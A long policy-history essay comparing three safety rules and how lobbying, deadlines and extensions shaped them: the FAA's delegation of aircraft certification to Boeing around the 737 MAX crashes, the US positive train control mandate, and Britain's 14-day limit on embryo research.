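Congress authorizes the FAA's programs, and the ticket taxes that help pay for them, for a few years at a time. When the authority lapsed for two weeks in 2011, the FAA sent nearly 4,000 employees home and the government lost roughly $30 million a day in taxes. Hardly anyone in Congress wants to repeat that, so the renewal is a must-pass bill, and every few years it gives lobbies a chance to change the law. Most voters who follow the bill care about fares, delays and airports, and very few will read a clause on certification procedure.

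In November 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules under the new delegation program. The program had also greatly reduced the agency's say over which company employees acted for it. Three months later Congress nevertheless passed the 2012 Act, which in Sections 312 and 313 required the FAA to work with industry on streamlining certification and interpreting its rules more consistently. According to Claims Journal (2019), lawmakers asked the agency to consider expanding the use of company designees, over the objections of some FAA staff. The FAA then set up a committee chaired jointly by one of its own managers and a Boeing official who worked on the company's delegation program. After hearing from this committee, the FAA decided to expand delegation.

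The 2018 renewal went further. Section 211 set the FAA performance goals that included "full utilization" of its powers to delegate. Section 212 required the FAA to approve a manual of the tasks a company's unit would perform and then "delegate fully" everything in it. The agency could take a task back only if an inspection or investigation showed that safety required it. This shifted the burden of proof onto the regulator, much as the 1976 chemicals law had done.

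Boeing had pushed hard for these clauses, which took up a few short paragraphs in a 463-page bill, according to The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019). The company argued that a slow FAA put it at a disadvantage against Airbus, its European rival. According to International Business Times, it also helped write a study that congressional aides consulted while drafting the law, and lobbied Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, where Boeing builds the 737, to introduce the language. The blog post *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) quotes Doug Anderson, a former FAA lawyer, as saying the Act "mandated regulatory capture." The Senate passed the bill 93 to 6, and President Trump signed it on October 5, 2018.

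### What delegation had to do with the crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On October 29, 2018, false readings triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight out of Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

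In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions on which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew something important and apparently did not pass it on:

- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." One of the FAA's designees agreed.
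- Four designees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds.
- In 2016 a designee questioned how pilots would cope with repeated activation and faulty sensor data. The concern stayed inside Boeing.

Not all of this broke the rules, because the designees often had no duty to report what they knew. Pressure from superiors probably mattered too. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the designees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure."

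The FAA also made mistakes unrelated to delegation. Its managers sometimes overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favor. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing delete MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made the system more powerful. The agency excused the MAX from modern standards for cockpit alerts after Boeing argued that meeting them would cost too much.

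The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which may explain the harsh language, but the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and survey. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical in January 2020 and supported continued delegation. The two views can be reconciled, because delegation had worked for decades on routine matters but failed on a new system that Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down.

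The 2018 Act had almost nothing to do with either crash. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, 19 months before the Act became law, and the agency itself, not Boeing, decided to let the aircraft keep flying in the five months between the crashes. The 2012 Act is more likely to have contributed, since the FAA expanded delegation while Boeing was developing the MAX. But problems with delegation predate that Act too. The FAA certified Boeing's 787 under the same delegation program in 2011 and had to ground it in 2013 after battery failures. Accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice. The 2018 Act would have mattered more for aircraft certified after it, but the crashes led to the 2020 reform before it could have much effect.

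### The 2020 Act, provision by provision

Families of the victims pressed for reform, and both parties supported it. In June 2020 senators introduced a bill that would effectively reverse the 2018 delegation clauses, according to the law firm Buchalter's *Proposed Legislation Repudiates Congress' Hands Off Policy Toward Aircraft Certification* (2020). Congress merged it with a House bill to form the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, as part of an omnibus spending bill, as many of the clauses that industry lobbies want also do.

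The Act kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over it (AVweb, *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*). Most of its main provisions address a specific failure in the MAX case.

| What went wrong | What the 2020 Act requires |
|---|---|
| The FAA knew too little about MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command |
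| The FAA let Boeing assess critical features | The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behavior before it delegates findings on critical design features |
| Boeing chose the people who acted for the FAA | The FAA must approve each member of the unit and assign advisers to them |
| Designees felt pressure | Supervisors who interfere face civil penalties, and the company must report interference to the FAA |
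| Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly | Manufacturers must use realistic response times, based on tests or other technical evidence |
| Boeing sold the MAX as needing little retraining | Manufacturers may not offer buyers rebates tied to training, and any promise about training needs a clear disclaimer until the FAA decides |
| Boeing updated a 1967 design piece by piece | The FAA must require safety assessments that consider a design change's effect on the whole aircraft |
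| Cockpit alerts confused the crews | Newly certified airliners must have a modern crew-alerting system from December 27, 2022 |
| Boeing's managers put schedules first | Manufacturers must run a safety management system with confidential reporting by employees, and outside experts must review Boeing's safety culture |
| The FAA lacked engineers | Congress authorized more than $75 million for technical staff |

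The provision on FAA approval fixes the weakness that the inspector general identified nine years earlier, before Congress widened delegation. Other provisions are weaker than they look. The duty to use realistic response times begins only after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of the assumptions used in designing and certifying aircraft. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct such as harassment or threats, or as other work that conflicts with the unit member's duties. This definition may not cover a manager who quietly gives a difficult engineer a smaller raise.

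The outside experts shared this concern in their February 2024 report, which came weeks after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. They found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had reorganized its unit to give managers fewer chances to retaliate, but they still could through pay and the ranking that decides who loses work first. At about that time, Peter DeFazio, who had led the House investigation, said the government still had not solved its Boeing problem, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FAA's 'cozy' relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout*.

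### The crew-alerting deadline

Most of the Act's requirements concerned procedure, and Boeing could meet them without redesigning anything. An exception was the requirement for a crew-alerting system, which must distinguish warnings from less urgent messages and help pilots decide what to deal with first. New designs have commonly had such a system since 1982, but the 737 family never did, because the FAA repeatedly let new versions keep the old cockpit.

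Congress gave manufacturers two years before the requirement took effect. Boeing could avoid it by getting its last two MAX models, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, certified in time, but both ran late. In 2022 Boeing lobbied for months for an exemption (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*). It had orders for more than 1,000 of the two models and reportedly threatened to cancel both (American Machinist, 2022, *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline*). Boeing also argued that it was safer for pilots who move between MAX models to have the same cockpit in each.

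Relatives of the crash victims opposed the exemption. Senator Cantwell, whom Boeing had lobbied to introduce the 2018 language, instead proposed granting it on the condition that airlines fit two improvements to the whole MAX fleet. Congressional leaders put both the exemption and the condition into the December 2022 spending bill. The families' campaign probably made an unconditional waiver harder to pass, though their influence is hard to separate from that of Cantwell, who chaired the committee that oversees the FAA.

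The exemption itself needed only a sentence. The 2020 text depended on when the FAA issued a certificate, and the new text excused any aircraft whose maker had applied for one before December 27, 2020. In return, the law set two dates that run from the certification of the MAX 10:

- After one year, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate to a newly built MAX without the improvements.
- After three years, nobody may operate any MAX without them.

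Boeing has to pay for two improvements. The first is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which gives the aircraft another source of data to check its sensors against. The second lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

This weakened the law, but it was arguably a good trade for passengers. The original deadline applied only to newly certified models, so it would have done nothing for the MAX 8s and 9s already in service. The condition covers all of them and deals directly with the sensor fault behind both crashes. But Boeing was already adding both improvements to the MAX 10, and many in the industry considered a fleetwide upgrade inevitable, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. Congress may have gained little beyond a legal deadline and a rule on who pays.

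A deadline tied to a regulated company's own schedule moves whenever the company is late, as this one did. In December 2022 Boeing expected the MAX 10 to be certified in late 2023 at the earliest, which would have put the final deadline around the end of 2026. The FAA certified it on October 20, 2026, so new aircraft must have the improvements from October 2027 and the existing fleet by October 2029 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash.

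Policy feedback can protect a safety rule when companies have invested in complying with it. But here the money had gone into a design that did not comply, and enforcing the rule would have wasted more of that money as the deadline approached. Congress might have done better to apply the requirement from the start to applications filed after the Act, and to demand the retrofit separately while public anger was at its height.

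### What Boeing has regained

The FAA took some powers from Boeing without waiting for Congress. It stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. In September 2025 it returned part of this work, and Boeing and the agency began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that inspectors found comparable quality in both sets of weeks, and that Boeing has issued the certificates for all new aircraft of both types since July 20, 2026. This comparison is better evidence than regulators usually have for such a decision, although Boeing knew throughout that the agency was monitoring it.

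Over the past year the FAA has also raised the cap on MAX production that it imposed after the panel blowout, from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years.

None of these decisions required a change in the law, because the 2020 Act mainly restricts how the FAA delegates the approval of designs. The agency has been slower and stricter on designs. It approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, and said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and crew alerting. It also required Boeing to redesign the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. The MAX 10 was the first airliner to go through the Act's full requirements, though the law had exempted it from the crew-alerting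 rule.

Congress renewed the FAA's authority in May 2024, four months after the panel blowout, when a request for looser oversight of Boeing would have been hard to defend. The U.S. Code lists no amendments by that law to the sections on interference, pilot training and crew alerting. The current authority expires at the end of September 2028, a few months after Boeing's delegation comes up for renewal and a year before the retrofit deadline. Any airline behind on the retrofit can then ask Congress to extend the deadline in the must-pass renewal bill.

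## Positive train control: a mandate delayed and then completed

US railroads won an extension of this kind in October 2015, when Congress gave them at least three more years to install a system that stops trains automatically. On December 29, 2020, two days before the final legal deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2020), which regulates rail safety, announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it.

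### What the system does

Positive train control (PTC) is a backup for the engineer who drives the train. Equipment along the track sends speed limits and stopping points by radio to a computer in the locomotive. If the engineer breaks a limit, the computer slows or stops the train. Federal law requires the system to prevent four things: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

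PTC does not protect people who walk on the tracks or whose cars are hit at road crossings. These two groups made up about 95 percent of the 7,695 rail-related deaths in the ten years to February 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The disasters PTC does prevent are rare, so it was hard to justify by the number of lives it would save.

### From advice to mandate

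In August 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then recommended that FRA study automatic train control. It put the technology on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990, and in 1997 it urged FRA to require it wherever passenger trains run. FRA answered that the equipment was expensive and that passenger lines would gain little unless freight railroads, which own much of the track, invested too. In 2004 FRA told Congress that the costs exceeded the direct safety benefits.

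In 2005, a train carrying chlorine ran through a wrongly set switch, and the gas killed nine people. The crash changed the politics somewhat, and a 2007 bill would have required PTC in some circumstances. Then, on September 12, 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the engineer was texting. President George W. Bush signed the mandate 34 days later. Supporters already had a bill before Congress, so they could act while the public was still paying attention.

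The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required railroads to install positive train control by December 31, 2015. The mandate covered about 70,000 miles of main lines with regular passenger service and busy freight lines that carry chemicals dangerous to inhale. Railroads could choose their own technology, but the systems had to be interoperable, so that one company's locomotives would respond to the equipment on another company's track.

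### The cost and the first concessions

In 2009 FRA estimated that PTC would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain. It put the safety benefits at $90 million a year, less than a ninth of the maintenance cost. An earlier FRA study had found that PTC could have prevented about seven deaths a year between 1987 and 1997. At that rate, maintenance would cost roughly $120 million per death avoided, ignoring injuries and damage, which is more per life than the cost the judges objected to when they overturned the asbestos ban.

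The mandate never faced such a test in court because, like the 1991 airbag mandate, it came directly from Congress. FRA could hardly have issued the same rule on its own, given what it had told Congress in 2004.

FRA also projected business benefits of $4 billion a year, but these depended on a more advanced system that tracks every train continuously. US freight railroads judged that system too expensive and too slow to install by the deadline. Shippers expected the railroads to pass the cost on to them.

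The largest lasting concession came through rulemaking. Railroads realized they could avoid PTC on some lines by rerouting toxic cargo. A Senate bill to exempt those lines failed, but FRA made much the same change by rule in 2012, which removed about 10,000 miles from the mandate. FRA also gave small railroads until 2020 to equip their locomotives.

The first attempts to move the deadline itself failed that year. The Senate passed a highway bill that would have let the Transportation Department grant extensions one year at a time until 2018. A House committee's bill would have moved the deadline to 2020 and let railroads use other safety measures on lines without passenger trains. The final highway law included neither provision.

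### The 2015 extension

By 2015 most railroads were clearly going to miss the deadline. Of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed for *Positive Train Control* (2015), 20 expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date. A PTC system has more than 20 major components, many of which had never been built before, and few companies supplied them. One large freight railroad had to determine which of 260 other railroads using its track needed the equipment.

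On May 12 an Amtrak train entered a 50-mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight passengers. PTC would have prevented the crash, but Amtrak had not yet switched it on there.

FRA said it would start fining railroads in January 2016. In autumn 2015, several large freight railroads told Congress that, without an extension, they would no longer allow passenger trains or carry toxic chemicals on the affected lines. The threat was credible because a line that carried neither did not need PTC. Carrying out the threat would have halted many commuter trains and much of Amtrak's service, since both often run on freight companies' track. Shippers, labor and retailers also supported an extension, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015).

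Congress put the extension into a stopgap highway-funding law, a must-pass bill, which President Obama signed on October 29. The deadline moved to December 31, 2018. FRA had to allow up to two more years, but only to a railroad that had done certain things first, which the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* lists:

- It had installed all its PTC hardware and acquired all the radio spectrum it needed by the end of 2018.
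- It had trained its employees.
- It had PTC in use or on trial across most of its required network, if it was Amtrak or one of the largest freight railroads. Smaller railroads generally needed a trial on one section.
- It had certified in writing that it would comply fully by the new date.

Each railroad also had to report yearly progress figures for hardware, training and route miles, which FRA had to publish. A railroad that missed its own yearly hardware targets risked a fine. In return, Congress barred FRA from rejecting the railroads' revised plans as a whole. During the transition, Congress also exempted trains whose PTC had failed from the usual operating restrictions, provided they ran at least as safely as before the system existed.

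### Completion and afterwards

At the end of 2018 the largest freight railroads had PTC operating on 44,695 of their 53,732 required miles, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Freight Railroads Have Implemented PTC on Over 80 Percent of Required Miles*. They finished in 2020 after spending nearly $11.5 billion. FRA had estimated the cost for all railroads, including passenger lines, at about $14 billion. The federal government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

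An early estimate in *Positive Train Control*, by Resor, Smith and Patel, had been far lower, at $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion for 99,000 miles, or $23,000 to $44,000 a mile. The large freight railroads spent about $214,000 a mile. The estimate was too low by a factor of five to nine, whereas opponents of safety rules often exaggerate the cost.

Congress has since strengthened the mandate. In 2021 it required railroads to report every quarter on PTC failures and on accidents that PTC probably prevented. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) explains that the second Trump administration's deregulation program changed these reporting rules in July 2025 only to delete a duplicate requirement, so the quarterly reports continue.

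Some of the hazard remains. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews should have been moving slowly enough to stop within half the distance they could see. At restricted speed, PTC typically enforces only a maximum speed and cannot detect a standing train, and FRA is concerned that some crews rely on it too much. Still, the mandate is in force, FRA monitors it, and it covers the accidents that Congress had in mind.

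### What the delay cost in lives

The NTSB has investigated more than 150 accidents since Darien that PTC could have prevented, according to its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). By the NTSB's count, these accidents had caused 298 deaths and 6,763 injuries through May 2015, according to the Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. The death toll had reached 303 by February 2019, according to CNN (2019). The NTSB counted 29 deaths since the 2008 Act in a 2018 statement reposted by the blog Metroforensics (2018).

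| Period | State of the duty | Deaths PTC could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| August 1969 to October 2008 | Advice only | About 270 |
| October 2008 to May 2015 | Mandate in place, original deadline ahead | About 25 |
| June 2015 to February 2019 | Mostly under the extension | About 5 |

The split is approximate because the totals may not cover the same crashes, and one disaster the size of Chatsworth would change the last row completely. But most of the harm clearly came before Congress acted. Railroads could not have installed today's PTC in 1970, but simpler systems that stop a train when the engineer misses a signal had existed since the 1920s, and the line at Chatsworth had none.

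The extension itself probably did less harm than its row in the table suggests. In December 2017 an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, killing three people, and in February 2018 another Amtrak train hit a parked freight train in South Carolina. Railroads were still installing PTC at both places. Keeping the 2015 deadline would have prevented these crashes only if the equipment could have been ready by then, or if the railroads had stopped running the trains. A shutdown would have sent many passengers onto the roads, which are more dangerous. The strongest criticism of the railroads and FRA concerns the years before 2015, when FRA did not collect enough information to tell which railroads were falling behind.

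### Why the mandate survived

Under the theory of concentrated costs, this mandate should have failed, because a few companies paid billions of dollars and the benefit to each passenger was tiny.

The law named a technology and defined it by its functions, so anyone could count the miles of track that had it. The clear definition helped the mandate last but was not enough by itself, since Congress banned the seat-belt interlock, which was just as well defined. PTC also had the advantage that passengers never notice it.

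The mandate's measurable goal did little until the railroads' progress was made public. The original Act, as printed in the 2008 edition of the U.S. Code, required only one progress report, due from the government in 2012. After 2015, the public could see which railroads were behind. In mid-2018, FRA named three commuter railroads, including New Jersey Transit, that risked losing the further extension because they had installed less than 90 percent of their hardware.

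Repeated crashes probably made it impossible to argue against PTC itself, and the railroads asked for more time rather than repeal. Congress still granted the extension less than six months after the Philadelphia crash. In February 2018, days after the South Carolina crash, the freight railroads' trade association promised Congress that its largest members would finish installation that year (Hamberger 2018).

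Money already spent also mattered. By the end of 2015, freight railroads had spent more than $6 billion of an expected $9 billion to $10 billion, according to Progressive Railroading's *AAR outlines PTC progress, sets goals for 2016* (2016). Repeal would still have saved them the remaining installation cost and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in maintenance, so past spending cannot be the whole explanation. Railroads may also have hoped that PTC would let them run freight trains with one-person crews. If so, they have gained little so far, because a 2024 FRA rule generally requires two people.

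Public grants better explain how commuter lines could comply than why the law survived. The large freight railroads covered their own costs. Commuter lines belong mostly to state and local agencies, which had little spare money and could have made a sympathetic case for an exemption. By August 2015 FRA had given passenger railroads more than $650 million and lent nearly $1 billion for New York's commuter lines, according to METRO Magazine.

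Canada offers a rough comparison. Its two largest railroads had to install PTC on their US lines, so they know how to operate it. But Canadian accident investigators were still pressing for PTC in 2026, according to Progressive Railroading's *Canada board continues push for PTC following near-collision*. Experience with the technology has evidently not been enough for it to spread in Canada without a mandate.

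### When a delay leads to repeal

A delay leads to compliance when companies have to keep investing while they wait. If they don't have to do anything until the new deadline, they can use the time to lobby against the requirement, and the more they expect to win, the less they will spend on complying. Two of the best signs of whether a delay will lead to compliance are therefore what the extension requires in the meantime and whether companies object to the deadline or to the requirement itself.

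The airbag rule that the Reagan administration rescinded had not required carmakers to install anything before its first deadline. Colorado likewise set no interim steps when it postponed its AI law, which it later replaced. The new dates for the European Union's postponed duties on high-risk AI systems have not yet arrived.

PTC could have ended the same way. The mandate was probably most at risk in 2012, when railroads had spent less and the House committee's bill would have let them use substitutes for PTC on freight-only lines. That would have repealed part of the mandate while appearing to postpone it. The Senate's version would have required only a good-faith effort, with no hardware targets, so railroads could have reached 2018 with much less equipment in place and a stronger case for another delay.

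A mandate in an agency rule would also have been easier to repeal. A new administration could have cited FRA's own figures, which showed costs far above benefits, as a reason to rescind it. Because the mandate was in a statute, opponents needed a majority in both chambers to remove it, and few legislators would have wanted to vote for that after the Philadelphia derailment.

The railroads' shutdown threat would probably not have won repeal, because Congress could end the threat by extending the deadline, which was much easier for legislators than abandoning the system. Repeal would have required railroads to refuse an extension and hold out at a time when they had not yet bought most of the equipment and no recent crash was in the news.

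## The 14-day limit on embryo research in Britain

Unlike the train-control mandate, Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research placed almost no burden on scientists for its first 25 years, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for two weeks. Since about 2016, the limit has stopped researchers from doing experiments they could otherwise attempt, and many of them want Parliament to extend it.

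The 14-day limit is as much an ethical rule as a safety rule. Research on a two-week-old embryo endangers no patient or bystander, and the embryo has no nervous system, so it cannot feel pain. The rule exists because many people think a human embryo deserves some respect, and because the public wanted to be assured that scientists would stop somewhere.

### Why the committee chose a number

In Britain nobody may create a human embryo in a laboratory, or do research on one, without a license. No license can allow an embryo to be kept or used after the primitive streak appears. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* treats the streak as having appeared after 14 days at the latest, not counting time spent frozen, so the limit is the same for embryos that develop slowly.

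A US government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979 (Chan 2018, *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*). In 1982, after the birth of the first test-tube baby, the British government asked Mary Warnock to chair a committee of 16 on the new science. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) reconstructed the committee's discussions from government files released in 2016.

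The public mood was hostile to experiments on embryos. By November 1983 the committee and the government had received 284 letters against them and eight in favor of in vitro fertilization (IVF). A civil servant's memo records that Warnock privately had no objection to experiments at any stage, but accepted that public feeling required a cut-off.

Staff gave members three possible limits: five or six days, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb; 11 or 12 days, when it finishes implanting; and 14 days. A Home Office inspector had suggested 20 days. A briefing paper warned that proposed limits tended to reflect how long an embryo could survive in a dish at the time, so "a breakthrough in technology" could overturn them.

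Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, gave a better reason. Until the primitive streak forms, at around 14 days, an embryo can still split into twins or fail to develop at all, so it is not yet a definite individual. The committee's 1984 report also noted that the nervous system starts to develop at about 17 days, and that stopping a few days earlier would rule out any chance of pain.

Warnock wanted the law to specify a number of days, not only a stage of development. In a 2008 interview she told Franklin that if the law named only a stage, another scientist could always find a more important one, or somebody could claim that a particular embryo was developing late, whereas days could be marked off on a calendar. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous" and said there was no real point at which an embryo becomes special.

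Basing the rule on a principle instead of a number of days would have required the committee to decide whether an embryo is a person, and its members were never going to agree on that. Even with the 14-day limit, seven of the 16 dissented on embryo research. Chan describes the limit as a policy compromise between groups whose moral views could not be reconciled. But people who accept a limit for different reasons may have no shared reason to refuse a longer one.

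### How scientists avoided a ban

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the report in autumn 1984 opposed all embryo research. In December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban creating or using embryos for anything except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. According to The Spectator (1985), the vote had probably destroyed the committee's compromise.

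Powell's bill was a private member's bill, which opponents can often defeat by delay because such bills get so little debating time. In June a supporter asked the House to let the debate continue without a fixed end time, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. The request failed and the bill died. Parliamentary procedure protected the status quo, as it does in the US Congress, but in this case that meant scientists could still legally experiment on embryos with no statutory limit.

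Researchers used the reprieve well, according to Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*. Three Cambridge researchers whose five-year project was at risk had begun writing to MPs and newspapers in late 1984. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority. Applicants for a licence had to explain why studies on other species would not be enough, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*. That November the campaigners founded a lobby group called Progress, which soon won the support of disability charities.

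Their most effective argument was the prospect of a test that did not yet exist for humans. Doctors would take a cell from an IVF embryo, check it for an inherited disease and transfer only healthy embryos to the womb. In a 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic disease. The argument also split their opponents. Powell approved of such testing, and some of his allies withdrew their support because it meant discarding embryos.

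Powell's supporters challenged scientists to name the projects his bill would stop. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure led researchers to start serious work on embryo testing in 1986. Johnson was one of the Cambridge campaigners, so he is not a neutral historian, but the dates fit their argument. McLaren wrote a pessimistic review of embryo testing in mid-1984 and an enthusiastic article in March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill.

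In 1990 the government introduced its own bill, which let MPs choose between banning embryo research and licensing it. Hansard records that the government promised a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. On April 23 MPs rejected a ban by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, published by the Christian Institute, a campaign group that opposes such research. Five days earlier, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London had announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. Robert Winston, who led the team, believed the news had decisively changed opinion in Parliament.

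Between 1985 and 1990, support for a ban fell only from 238 to 195, while opposition rose from 66 to 366, as 257 more MPs voted. The campaign may have converted fewer opponents of research than it seemed to, and mostly brought out MPs who had stayed away from the 1985 debate, which was held on a Friday on a private member's bill. The 1987 general election had also changed the membership of the Commons.

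The Act made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond the limit and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and laboratories. In exchange for this supervision, scientists got legal protection for their work on embryos before day 14. Opponents of the research had wanted much more, but they got a limit where there had been none.

### What Parliament loosened

The 1990 Act originally allowed research only into infertility, contraception and congenital disease. Ministers could add purposes by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and in 2001 they added research on serious disease and on how embryos develop. This allowed work on embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Only a new Act of Parliament, however, can change the 14-day limit.

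The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* removed a ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, a technique related to cloning. It also changed the start of the 14-day count from the day egg and sperm are mixed to the day the process of creating the embryo begins. A cloned embryo is not made by mixing egg and sperm, so under the old wording the count would have had no start. Parliament fixed this gap before it became a serious case of policy drift.

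In 2015 further regulations let clinics create embryos with a donor's mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, so that women with faulty mitochondria could avoid passing on disease. Franklin quotes the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who found that none of these steps caused the uproar or deadlock that similar proposals did in Germany and the United States. They credit extensive public consultation. The fixed limit probably helped too, since ministers could tell anxious voters that 14 days still applied.

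Researchers can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm. These embryo models have no obvious first day from which to count the 14 days. They fall outside Britain's rules, and since 2024 only a voluntary code has covered them, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The Council wants Parliament to treat them as distinct from embryos and to ban anyone from implanting them in a person or an animal. Classing them as embryos could stop the research, as a similar legal interpretation effectively did in Australia. The 14-day limit still applies to embryos, but until Parliament acts it does not cover models that may come to resemble them closely.

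### Did the limit last because it cost nothing?

When the committee chose 14 days, laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only a few days. In 2016 two teams reported growing them well past the seventh day, the previous technical barrier. Both stopped at 13 or 14 days, citing the rule. Calls to extend the limit soon followed.

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the 14-day limit hardly restricted anyone until it became possible to break it, and that scientists then asked for a longer limit. She suggests it may never have been a moral constraint, only a symbol of what the public would accept. If she is right, 26 of the limit's 36 years provide little evidence of how well it can withstand pressure.

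The other restrictions in the 1990 Act support her argument. The list of permitted purposes lasted about ten years, until stem cell research made it inconvenient, and the ban on replacing nuclei lasted 18 years. The 14-day limit, which did not hinder researchers in that period, stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because ministers could widen the list of purposes by regulation.

Franklin and Jackson (2024), in *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, instead attribute the rule's stability to how carefully it fitted social expectations. This explains well why the public accepted the whole system, but it explains the timing less well, because public expectations did not suddenly change in 2016, whereas the burden on scientists did.

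Scientists' interests explain more. The Act protected research they valued, and the limit reassured everyone else without holding back their work, so until 2016 they had good reason to defend both. Laboratories and clinics that relied on the Act's licenses also came to support it, which is a form of policy feedback. After 2016 scientists valued the protection as much as before, but the limit now held back their research.

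Even so, the limit has restricted feasible research for ten years and is still in force, so the claim that a rule lasts only until it binds is too strong. Both teams obeyed it in 2016, when a few more days might have taught them a great deal. It has held partly because only a new Act can change it, and a bill would let MPs reopen many other issues. The 1990 Act also cut the time limit for most abortions from 28 weeks to 24, and any government that amends it can expect MPs to argue about abortion again. The difficulty of passing legislation saved embryo research from a ban in 1985 and now helps to preserve the limit on it.

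### Pressure for 28 or 30 days

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which writes the field's main professional guidelines, had long told researchers not to grow embryos past 14 days. In 2021 it dropped its outright prohibition and called for public discussion of whether to change the limit. *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, links this step to the new culture techniques. The change did not affect British law, but it removed an argument that the limit reflected an international scientific consensus.

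The HFEA recommended extending the limit in late 2024. Its announcement did not specify a new limit, but the BioNews article *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* did. BioNews belongs to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the scientists' 1985 campaign, and the HFEA's chief executive announced the recommendation at the charity's annual conference. He argued that the research could yield valuable information and help keep Britain a place where science can flourish. The HFEA also acknowledged the view that researchers should first learn more from the 14 days they have.

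On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended allowing embryo research for up to 30 days, after a review that included a citizens' summit of about 110 people. The extra time would let researchers study how organs begin to form and how the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Anyone who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for the project, and the HFEA would approve that limit and enforce it as a condition of the license.

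Smajdor objects that the public's support rested on benefits promised by the scientists who stand to gain most, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. This is a fair reason to discount the promised benefits, but it does not show that 14 days is the right number. Nobody had much reason to examine that number while it restricted nothing. Chan argues that being able to grow embryos for longer does not justify doing so, but that the knowledge researchers might gain must be given some weight.

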